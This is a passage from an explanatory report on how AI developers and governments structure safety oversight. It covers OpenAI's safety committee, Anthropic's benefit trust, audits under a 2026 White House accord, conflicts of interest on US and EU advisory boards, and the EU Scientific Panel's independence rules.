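OpenAI instead gave the job to its own directors. Its board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as an initial member. He was both a member of the committee and an addressee of its warnings, since it would be reviewing decisions made under him. He left the committee that September.

OpenAI then named four directors to the committee. The chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. OpenAI said company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

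The committee normally gets involved late. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The committee can then examine the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. By then, managers have taken a position, and the people briefing the committee work for them. This is the information problem that Schuett and colleagues describe, except that directors have a legal right to ask for more.

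The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee in October 2025. They oversee the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so they could have challenged OpenAI's plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. They agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The committee stays with the nonprofit and can require safety measures, up to halting a release. Its chair may observe meetings of the commercial board but may not be a director there. When the commercial directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

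The condition on the chair mattered because nearly all the other nonprofit directors at the time also sat on the commercial board. Someone who holds both seats may approve a launch plan in one meeting and review its safety in another. Only one member of the committee, the chair, was free of this conflict.

Legal power over a company may also be less useful than it appears. In November 2023, before the committee existed, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Schuett and colleagues list employees' threats to quit as one way to make a company follow advice it could legally ignore, but in this case such threats overturned a decision the directors were legally entitled to make.

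In September 2026, the committee gained a more outspoken member, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also joined the nonprofit board and became a non-voting observer on the commercial board, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) saw a "meaningful risk" that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

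OpenAI gave a seat to Christiano, who was prepared to criticise it publicly straight away, and this counts against the idea that a company only appoints people who will keep quiet. But his statement was a personal one about the whole industry, not a committee's warning about a particular model, and he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that his appointment can't meet.

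A letter from three former employees raises a different doubt, about whether bad news still reaches the committee. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them in 2026. Their letter in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They write that they acted within the company's working norms, and that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them have left former colleagues afraid to speak. They say staff could previously disagree openly and consult independent safety organisations.

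The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and its authors acknowledge that other versions are circulating. Even so, they knew closely the work that a safety committee needs to hear about. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation examining it. If they are right about the mood among staff, the committee will depend more on official briefings just as its decisions become more consequential. The letter is also evidence that employees and former employees see the committee as a place to take a complaint, though it does not show whether the committee protects those who do.

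### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic separates the outsiders from the company by one more step. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors but doesn't review models or decide on releases. Anthropic's 2023 announcement described five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose and remove a growing part of the board of directors, and eventually a majority.

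Anthropic selected the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms. A trustee who annoys the company's managers can therefore stay if the other trustees support them. The trust has used its main power, which is to appoint members of the company's board of directors. In May 2025, for example, it appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

Suppose the trustees learn that next week Anthropic plans to release a model they consider unsafe. They can raise it with the directors, including those they chose. If the directors disagree, the trustees can replace some of them, but that is a drastic step and a slow one when the launch is a week away. A director chosen by the trustees also has duties to the company, and nothing in the 2023 description requires her to follow their instructions. The trust is better suited to changing who runs Anthropic over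 several years than to giving an urgent warning.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises as the trust gains seats. Anthropic called this a failsafe because the arrangement was new and might go wrong. The argument is reasonable, since five people who answer mainly to one another could also make serious mistakes. But investors are the group most likely to object when trustees put safety ahead of revenue, and the 2023 announcement did not give the required percentages.

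Christiano was one of the first five trustees until he left in 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute. He has helped oversee both of these rival companies and has worked for one of them and for the government, so he has former colleagues at most of the places a warning might concern.

### Who stopped the release in 2026?

OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, according to the BBC, as cited in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The Safety and Security Committee has the power to make such a decision, but that does not show that it made this one.

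The MercoPress report doesn't support that, because it attributes the decision to OpenAI without naming who made it. The committee may have ordered the cancellation, managers may have decided on their own, or managers may have acted early because they expected the committee to object. Each possibility would imply something different about how well the committee works, and an announcement in the company's name is consistent with all three. OpenAI's pauses in training that year raise the same difficulty.

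For the same reason, the lack of a credited role doesn't show that the committee did nothing. Committees of directors usually work in private, and a company may prefer to present a safety decision as its own. The useful evidence would be a dated record of what the committee saw, what it asked for and whether managers had already decided. At Anthropic, the trust would normally affect a pause only through the directors it had elected, so its influence would be even harder to trace.

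### What developers put in writing

If outsiders can't watch these bodies at work, they can still check what companies have committed to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' published policies for handling catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they gave their reasoning and the passages they relied on.

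One group of criteria covers governance: who makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audit, oversight by the board of directors, the company's attitude to risk, and openness. The median developer scored 20 per cent on this group. A developer that matched the best score among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 75 per cent. This gap was wider than in any other part of the assessment, although governance should be among the easier parts to improve because older industries have already worked out how to do it. Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent.

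In the detailed results, the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati developer G42 each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit. Schuett and colleagues had recommended both functions because a risk officer gives the directors one person to hold responsible, and internal auditors are among the better sources of unbiased information. At many developers, then, a board that wanted to give a warning would have no documented internal auditor to inform it and no documented risk officer to act on the warning.

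Under most of the policies, companies could also ignore a warning. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments to major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification.

These scores rate what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring required judgement. They accept that low marks may be natural in a young field measured against industries with decades of practice. Companies also revise these policies often, so a 2025 score can go out of date quickly.

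Vague wording may persist because precise wording now carries a legal risk. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Even so, a court could enforce a developer's promise to give its safety committee a veto, while a promise to "consider" the committee's views carries very little legal risk.

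### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) promised to add new layers of oversight (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is one page long and voluntary.

Each company agreed to four layers of controls, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes in full. First, the company monitors its own models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment. Finally, an "independent committee of the board of directors"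 receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

On paper, this would fill several of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found, because it requires a checking function inside the company and a committee for that function to report to. The committee resembles OpenAI's more than Google's council, because its members would be directors. But the wording doesn't expressly give the committee the power to delay a release.

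Each company's board of directors would appoint the committee meant to oversee that company, and the committee's independence would depend on who elects the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board that would appoint Meta's committee.

The developers also choose their auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord establishes no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord doesn't specify whether managers or the new committee should hire the auditors. In 2002, American law gave a committee of independent directors the job of hiring the auditors of listed companies' financial accounts, so that managers could not reward a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.

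The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that letting companies choose their auditors avoids the usual problems of government licensing while still letting a knowledgeable outsider test the companies' claims. This would give the public assurance if auditors were willing to lose a client over an unfavourable report. But very few companies build the most advanced models, so an auditor that lost one as a client could lose a large part of its business.

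Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord never defines who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to assess those controls. Or it could agree a narrow scope with the auditor, leave out the most serious risks, and let customers take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, and independent reviewers to check their work. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, and stricter qualifications would probably bring it business. But she describes the gap accurately, and Cato also describes the freedom it gives companies, with approval.

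Enforcement is uncertain too. MercoPress reported that the accord sets no consequences for breaking it, and the Australian law professor Kimberlee Weatherall complained that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". Cato suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers, could punish a signatory for breaking a public promise. It would be easy to prove that a developer had no auditor when it claimed to have one, but much harder to prove that an existing auditor was not "independent", because the signatories never agreed on what the word means.

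On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary. The force is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The audit profession has also started to prepare. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an organisation that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. On 6 November, more than five weeks after the signing, she was still asking the companies to set minimum qualifications for the people who would assess them.

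On the day of the signing, Trump had also announced a board to oversee the area. He did not name its members, so it was unclear whether they would include executives of the six companies.

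## What changes when company executives sit on government advisory boards?

The Biden administration had already put the heads of four of those six companies on a government board. In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose 22 members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nine months later, under a new president, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. They included the industry members of the older Cyber Safety Review Board, which had published a report severely criticizing Microsoft the previous spring.

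### The AI Safety and Security Board

An executive order by President Biden required the Department of Homeland Security to create the AI board (Biometric Update, *DHS forms new board to advise on AI deployments in critical infrastructure*). According to the department's announcement, the board was to advise the homeland security secretary, the companies that run critical infrastructure and the public on using AI safely (SecurityInfoWatch, *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors*, 2024). It would also recommend ways for power grids, pipelines and internet providers to prepare for trouble caused by AI (Shepardson, *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*, 2024). Its mandate covered AI in infrastructure rather than whether a particular model was safe to release.

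| Background | Seats | Members' organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Adobe, Nvidia, AMD, Cisco |
| Companies that mainly use AI | 3 | Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, Northrop Grumman |
| Civil rights groups, research and academia | 6 | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Center for Democracy and Technology, Brookings, Humane Intelligence, Stanford University |
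| Public officials | 3 | Governor of Maryland, mayor of Seattle, White House science office |

Technology companies held 45 per cent of the seats, and they and their customers together held 59 per cent. Some of the ten technology companies do not build advanced models, but Nvidia, AMD and Cisco sell equipment to companies that do.

*Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board*, Medial's short summary of the coverage, reports that some experts saw conflicts of interest in this line-up. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the Homeland Security secretary, told reporters that the members understood the board was not there to develop their business. His reply addresses their motives, but a conflict of interest can exist without bad motives. An executive can sincerely want a safe power grid and still believe that the grid's operator, not the model's developer, should pay for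 the testing.

The board's main piece of work was a framework that the department developed with it and published in November 2024. It divided voluntary responsibilities among five groups: cloud and computing companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. Under the framework, developers should, for instance, test models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of those that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. Operators should maintain strong cybersecurity and be open about how they use AI.

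All five groups had members on the board, so it was made up of the people it addressed, much like the ESRB. This helps in dividing up work because each group can say what it is able to do. The drawback is that the board had ten technology executives and only three of their customers. Outsiders can't tell whether the executives pushed work onto the customers, although the line about independent assessments suggests that developers did not simply write their own terms. The framework also named no company that had fallen short.

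### How the Cyber Safety Review Board handled Microsoft

The Department of Homeland Security launched the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, roughly as air accident investigators examine crashes. Its chair, Robert Silvers, told a Lawfare podcast that half its members were the federal government's leading cybersecurity officials. The other half came from outside government, and many of them worked for technology and security companies.

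In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into mailboxes that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The State Department, one of the victims, noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft.

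When the board took up the case that August, its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, recused herself. She was a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft in email and cloud computing, so the concern was that the report might be too harsh on Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch served as acting deputy chair in her place. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that also competes with Microsoft, but he had left in 2020, and his former job was not treated as a conflict.

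The board had no power to demand documents, so it relied on voluntary data and interviews from 20 organisations and experts, and Microsoft cooperated. This evidence was enough to catch a false explanation. In September 2023 Microsoft had said publicly that the key probably leaked through a crash file, a record that software saves when it fails. It later told the board that it had found no crash file containing the key, but it corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. Neither Microsoft nor the board established how the hackers got the key.

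The Cyber Safety Review Board published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in April 2024. The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). It described a "cascade" of avoidable errors and criticised Microsoft for failing to detect the theft of the key on its own, lacking protections that other cloud companies had, and taking so long to correct an inaccurate explanation. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to take charge of the reforms and publish a timetable.

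These were only recommendations, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the report before a House committee in June 2024. The company also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. It had started a security programme in November 2023, during the review, so the report probably sped up a change already under way. Microsoft also had a reason to listen that many companies would not have, because it is a large supplier to the government, whose officials filled half the board.

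This is partial evidence that industry members can judge industry, since people from technology companies helped to produce harsh findings about Microsoft, one of the biggest of them. But no serving Microsoft executive sat on the board by then, so the case tests the recusal of a competitor rather than what happens when a member takes part in a review of their own company.

Recusal didn't address critics' other objections. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, witnesses called for more independence from industry and for full-time staff, since board members were doing this work alongside their regular jobs. The board's choice of cases was also a weakness. Biden's order creating the board told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product, among other things. The board instead examined a flaw in Log4j, a piece of free software.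 The department said others had already studied SolarWinds closely. A Microsoft lawyer was one of the board's first members, and nothing shows that she influenced the decision. But recusal normally applies after a board has opened a case, so it offers little protection if a conflict of interest keeps the board from opening one.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, acting Homeland Security secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees "effective immediately", as Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported. He cited the "misuse of resources" and the need to focus on national security, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Some members had resigned before his memo went out.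 The memo was broad enough to cover the department's AI board too, and Trump revoked the Biden order that led to that board the same day.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was in the middle of an investigation when the memo removed the people from outside government who were working on it. Late in 2024, the board had begun to examine how a Chinese-backed group known as Salt Typhoon had hacked nine American telecommunications companies, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Any loss from the AI board is much harder to identify, because that board had finished its framework and had no comparable public investigation under way.

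In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former member of one of the department's committees called the dismissals dangerous and political, and predicted that future committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear. The prediction sounds stronger than the evidence for it, because the dismissals don't look like a reprisal for any particular finding. The department's memo dismissed everyone at once, including members of committees whose work had nothing to do with technology companies. The next members could still react as they would to a reprisal, because they now know that a single memo can end their work and that a prominent employer won't protect them. The dismissed members included the chief executives of several of the world's most valuable companies as well as academics.

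The department went further on 12 March 2025, when it gave notice that it was terminating discretionary advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. A discretionary committee is one that an agency sets up without a law requiring it.

### What "fairly balanced" requires

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the work it has to do. The act also calls for safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. A committee can be balanced without having equal numbers from each group. For example, a committee on reactor design may need mostly engineers, while one on where to put reactors would also need people who live nearby.

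Courts occasionally enforce the rule. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing broke it because all the members came from law enforcement. But courts have disagreed over how far they can judge balance at all, and the standard is loose enough that an agency can usually defend a lopsided committee by pointing to the committee's task. The board, with 13 company executives among its 22 members, might well have passed, because its subject was infrastructure that companies largely own.

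A court would probably never have heard that argument about the two Homeland Security boards. The department created both under a 2002 law that lets the secretary exempt a committee from the 1972 act, and the secretary used that exemption for the Cyber Safety Review Board because of its sensitive subject matter. Boards that deal with secret or dangerous information, as boards on severe AI risks often would, are therefore the most likely to fall outside the balance rule.

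US advisory boards also have two kinds of member, and the difference between them matters more than the number of executives. Representatives speak for an interest, such as the airlines or a trade union. They aren't expected to be neutral, so the rules on conflicts of interest mostly don't apply to them and they don't have to disclose their finances. Special government employees are appointed by an agency for their own judgement. They must file a confidential financial disclosure, and it is generally a crime for them to take part in a particular matter that affects their own finances or their employer's, unless the agency grants a waiver or an exemption applies.

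One of those exemptions lets an expert on a committee under the 1972 act work on a matter that affects her employer, as long as it affects the employer only as one company among many. An engineer at an AI developer could therefore advise on a rule for all advanced models, even though her employer would have to follow it, but she could not advise on an investigation of her employer.

Agencies can easily misclassify board members. Congress's audit office found in 2004 that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives when they wanted the experts' own judgement, which exempted those members from the disclosure rules. Readers of a committee's advice could then mistake a company's position for an independent opinion. A board with both kinds of member needs to make clear which is which, especially when it issues a warning.

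### The EU's Advisory Forum

Companies can't sit on the EU's Scientific Panel, but they can sit on the Advisory Forum, a separate body under Article 67 of the AI Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted experts with conflicts of interest to sit on the Forum instead of the Panel.

According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, the Commission selected 174 members for the forum from more than 700 applicants in industry, start-ups, academia and civil society. They serve for two years, renewable once, and elect their own co-chairs. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and three European standards bodies. The forum gives opinions and recommendations on matters such as technical standards at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which brings together the member states. It cannot send a qualified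 alert, which is a formal warning about a model, so companies on the forum do not vote on such warnings about their own models.

The AI Act requires its advisory forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and to balance small and large companies among its commercial members. About one in five members (36 of 174) represent organisations registered as non-profit, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, a guide from ECNL, a European centre that works on law for civil society groups. This doesn't show whether the forum is balanced, because universities also count as non-commercial and a trade association for large companies may be a non-profit. Counting members by who pays them would be a better measure.

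ECNL's main complaint is that the Commission was slow, taking nine months after applications closed to choose the forum's members. In April 2026, more than 35 civil society organisations and researchers urged the AI Office to make the forum a priority. The Commission announced the members on 1 June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*. The forum therefore missed the first half of the year, when the EU was preparing guidelines on banned and high-risk AI systems and amending the AI Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The first meeting was due on 19 June, according to the fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026), and at the time of ECNL's guide the forum still had no rules of procedure or co-chairs.

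A delay like this affects some members more than others. Large companies have lobbyists in Brussels and can put their case to officials whether or not a forum exists. A small charity may have no other regular access to them. So a forum with a fair list of members can still favour industry if it starts meeting after the important texts are finished.

### The Siemens chair as AI adviser

On 3 June 2026, two days after announcing the forum, the Commission gave an industry figure a much more direct role by appointing Jim Hagemann Snabe as its first special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe, a Danish businessman, has chaired the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens since 2018. He advises the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Henna Virkkunen, and is to write a report with recommendations. His subjects include data centres, chips, cloud services and large language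 models, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027.

The Commission argued that he had experience "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission". It said it had assessed his outside activities and found no conflict of interest. He would suspend his roles on the boards of Google Cloud and C3.ai, an American AI software company, but he remained chair of Siemens.

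Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish the AI envoy's declaration of interests and the full assessment, and to say when he would have to recuse himself (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). Alexandra Geese, a Green member, pointed to Siemens's data-centre equipment business and told the German Press Agency that the company's results depended heavily on the expansion of data centres (Bluewin, *New AI advisor to the EU*).

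Four campaign groups wanted the appointment revoked. Their letter of 10 June, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), notes that Siemens had recently lobbied to exclude AI covered by industry-specific laws from the AI Act and spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in the EU. The groups also found interests that the Commission's announcement had left out. Snabe sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres, and Temasek, an investment company with holdings in Amazon and Nvidia. By their account, he still owned C3.ai shares worth more than $4 million. If so, suspending his seat there ended his duties to the company but not his financial interest in it.

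The Commission replied that it had put safeguards in place, but wouldn't describe them. On 4 June its spokesperson, Balázs Ujvári, spoke of safeguards for the period after Snabe leaves the post and could return to industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). The next day he promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but withheld details, citing data protection, according to Cuomo's *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special* (2026). On Siemens's lobbying, the Commission answered that the AI Act was already in force and that Snabe would deal only with innovation, not legislation or regulation.

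This last point is the Commission's best argument, but it has two problems. The law was in force, but the EU was still amending it that spring. His role, as announced, also included "strategic policy considerations" meant to keep innovation and EU legislation consistent with each other. Officials may be able to keep the two apart in practice, but that would be easier to believe if the Commission had published the terms of his appointment.

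Secrecy about the safeguards does more damage than Snabe's Siemens post alone. Readers of his report could make allowances if he were openly an industry representative, or trust him as an independent expert if they had seen his interests. He is officially free of conflicts, but outsiders can't check the basis for that. He also advises alone, whereas even a badly composed board has members who can disagree with each other. If he withdrew from everything that affects Siemens, Bloom Energy or Temasek's investments, he would have to leave out data centres, which the Commission made a particular focus of his job.

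On 10 September the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry that at first concerned only the Commission's failure to answer the groups' letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). In response, Transparency International's EU office, one of the four groups, repeated its call for the Commission to withdraw the appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). A broader case, the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations and its Rules* (2026), followed on 12 November and covers the alleged conflict of interest. In 2015, as Bertuzzi recalls, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to deal with similar concerns about another special adviser, the German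 politician Edmund Stoiber.

### Which tasks suit industry members

Companies are most useful to a government board as a source of facts, which they can provide without having a seat on it. Only Microsoft could tell investigators what its engineers had found in the company's records, and it did so as a witness. Board members from industry help more by noticing what such evidence leaves out, such as a missing log.

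Industry members are also well placed to judge whether advice is workable. Suppose a board wants hospitals to install every critical software patch within a day. An executive whose company supplies hospitals can explain that some patches would shut down medical equipment, and can say how long safe testing takes. She may exaggerate, because a longer deadline would save her company money. The board should therefore also hear from a hospital and a rival supplier, then set the deadline without her.

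An executive who votes on a warning about her own company has a personal stake in the result, through her salary and often her shares. She can give the board her knowledge as evidence before she withdraws, and her vote would add nothing to that evidence. The same applies to warnings about a competitor, as Adkins recognised by withdrawing, and to decisions about which incidents to investigate or how to word the findings.

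Recusal works when a warning concerns one company and most members work elsewhere, as in the Microsoft case. But a warning that advanced AI models in general had become too dangerous would have affected the business of all ten technology executives on the Homeland Security board. If all ten had withdrawn, 12 of the 22 members would have remained, three of them from companies that use the technology. If they had stayed, they would have been two votes short of a majority.

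## How independent is the expert panel that advises the EU's AI regulator?

Nobody on the EU's Scientific Panel is allowed to work for an AI developer, so it can't include AI executives as the Homeland Security board did. Members may still own shares in the industry, receive research grants from it or have worked in it before. All 60 also depend on the Commission, whose AI Office receives their warnings.

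### Sixty seats and 30 countries

The Commission took applications for the panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Zenner says hundreds of people applied. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of influential research, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, ranging from testing what a model can do to measuring the computing power used to train it.

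The European Commission's implementing regulation limited the choice of experts by nationality. Each EU country gets between one and three seats, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market. A country is guaranteed a seat only if a qualified national applies and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60.

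Zenner had urged the Commission to use this exception and appoint the best specialists, even if some countries went without a seat. The Commission's list of members includes nationals of all 27 EU countries, plus one each from Iceland and Norway, so Liechtenstein is the only country for which it may have used the exception. Nationals of these 29 countries make up 49 of the 60 members, one more than the minimum. The other 11 are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

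A panel member's nationality is a poor guide to which institutions they depend on. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish and counts towards the European quota, but he belongs to a research centre at Cambridge, outside the EU. So do Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who is Italian, and José Hernández-Orallo, who is Spanish, according to the University of Cambridge. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the selection of three members, who are from Egypt, Ukraine and China and do not count towards the quota.

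Two other members, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to belong to the same Cambridge centre, so five of the 60 panel members are or were affiliated with it. This isn't a conflict of interest under the panel's rules, and the regulation doesn't limit how many members may come from one institution. But people who have worked together may share blind spots, and a limit of three members per country doesn't address that.

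Members serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms without a stated limit. The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair by vote, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Nicolas Moës, a Belgian, as vice-chair.

### What the conflict rules forbid

The final conflict-of-interest rules are narrower than the Commission's first draft. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reported that the October 2024 draft would have admitted only experts with no conflict of interest, while the final text requires independence from AI providers. Bertuzzi (2025), writing for MLex, also counted the treatment of conflicts among the significant changes. Under the final text, work for a think tank or for copyright holders does not automatically disqualify an expert. An expert who advises publishers in a dispute with developers might be too harsh on those developers.

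Article 10 of the regulation bars members from being employees of a provider during their term, or having a contractual relationship with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) omits that qualification and rules out any job or contract with a provider from the application to the end of the term. If a provider paid a law professor €500 for a talk on contract law, the AI Office could decide under the regulation that her independence was intact, but she could not serve under the terms of the call.

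Taken literally, though, the call would exclude almost everyone. Under the EU AI Act, a provider is any person or body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A university that runs its own chatbot for students could therefore be a provider, which would make its professors employees of a provider. Anyone who pays for a ChatGPT subscription has a contract with OpenAI. The Commission can't have meant to exclude all these people, so it has to decide which contracts matter, and the regulation's wording allows this. Neither the call nor the regulation sets a minimum amount or gives examples of harmless contracts.

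If a case depended on the difference between the two rules, the regulation would probably prevail, because it is binding law and the call is a notice issued under it. But the regulation also requires the Commission to select experts by the criteria in the call. An applicant might therefore face the call's strict rule, while a sitting member who signed the same contract a year later could try to rely on the regulation's looser one.

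Both texts ban only current jobs and contracts, so a researcher could leave a developer one week and apply to the panel the next. The European Commission doesn't seem to regard past work for a developer as a drawback, since its announcement of the panel listed industry among the members' fields of experience. The rules also do not expressly forbid members to own a developer's shares, but members must disclose such ties on a form.

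| Tie | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Current job with a provider | Banned |
| Current contract with a provider | Banned if it could affect independence (regulation), or banned outright (call) |
| Jobs, consultancy and advisory posts in the past five years | Disclose |
| Research funding in the past five years, for the member or her research institution | Disclose |
| Current shareholdings | Disclose above €10,000 in one company, or from 5% of its votes |
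| Patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect | Disclose |
| Expert testimony or advocacy in the field in the past five years | Disclose |
| Interests of a spouse, parent or child | Disclose if they could seem to undermine the member's independence |

Panel members who work for organisations that test models are the hardest case. Suppose a member works for a non-profit that developers hire to look for dangerous abilities in their models. She may have no contract with a provider herself, because the developers contract with her employer. Yet her employer could lose work, or early access to new models, if she voted for an alert about a client. She would have to disclose her job, but the ban might not apply to her.

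Commission staff review each form and decide whether an interest could compromise the expert's judgement, or could reasonably seem to. A declared interest does not automatically count as a conflict. If staff find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint the expert or can bar her from certain meetings, drafting work, discussions or votes, among other restrictions. These powers cover much of what the ban leaves out, if officials use them.

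### What outsiders can learn from the declarations

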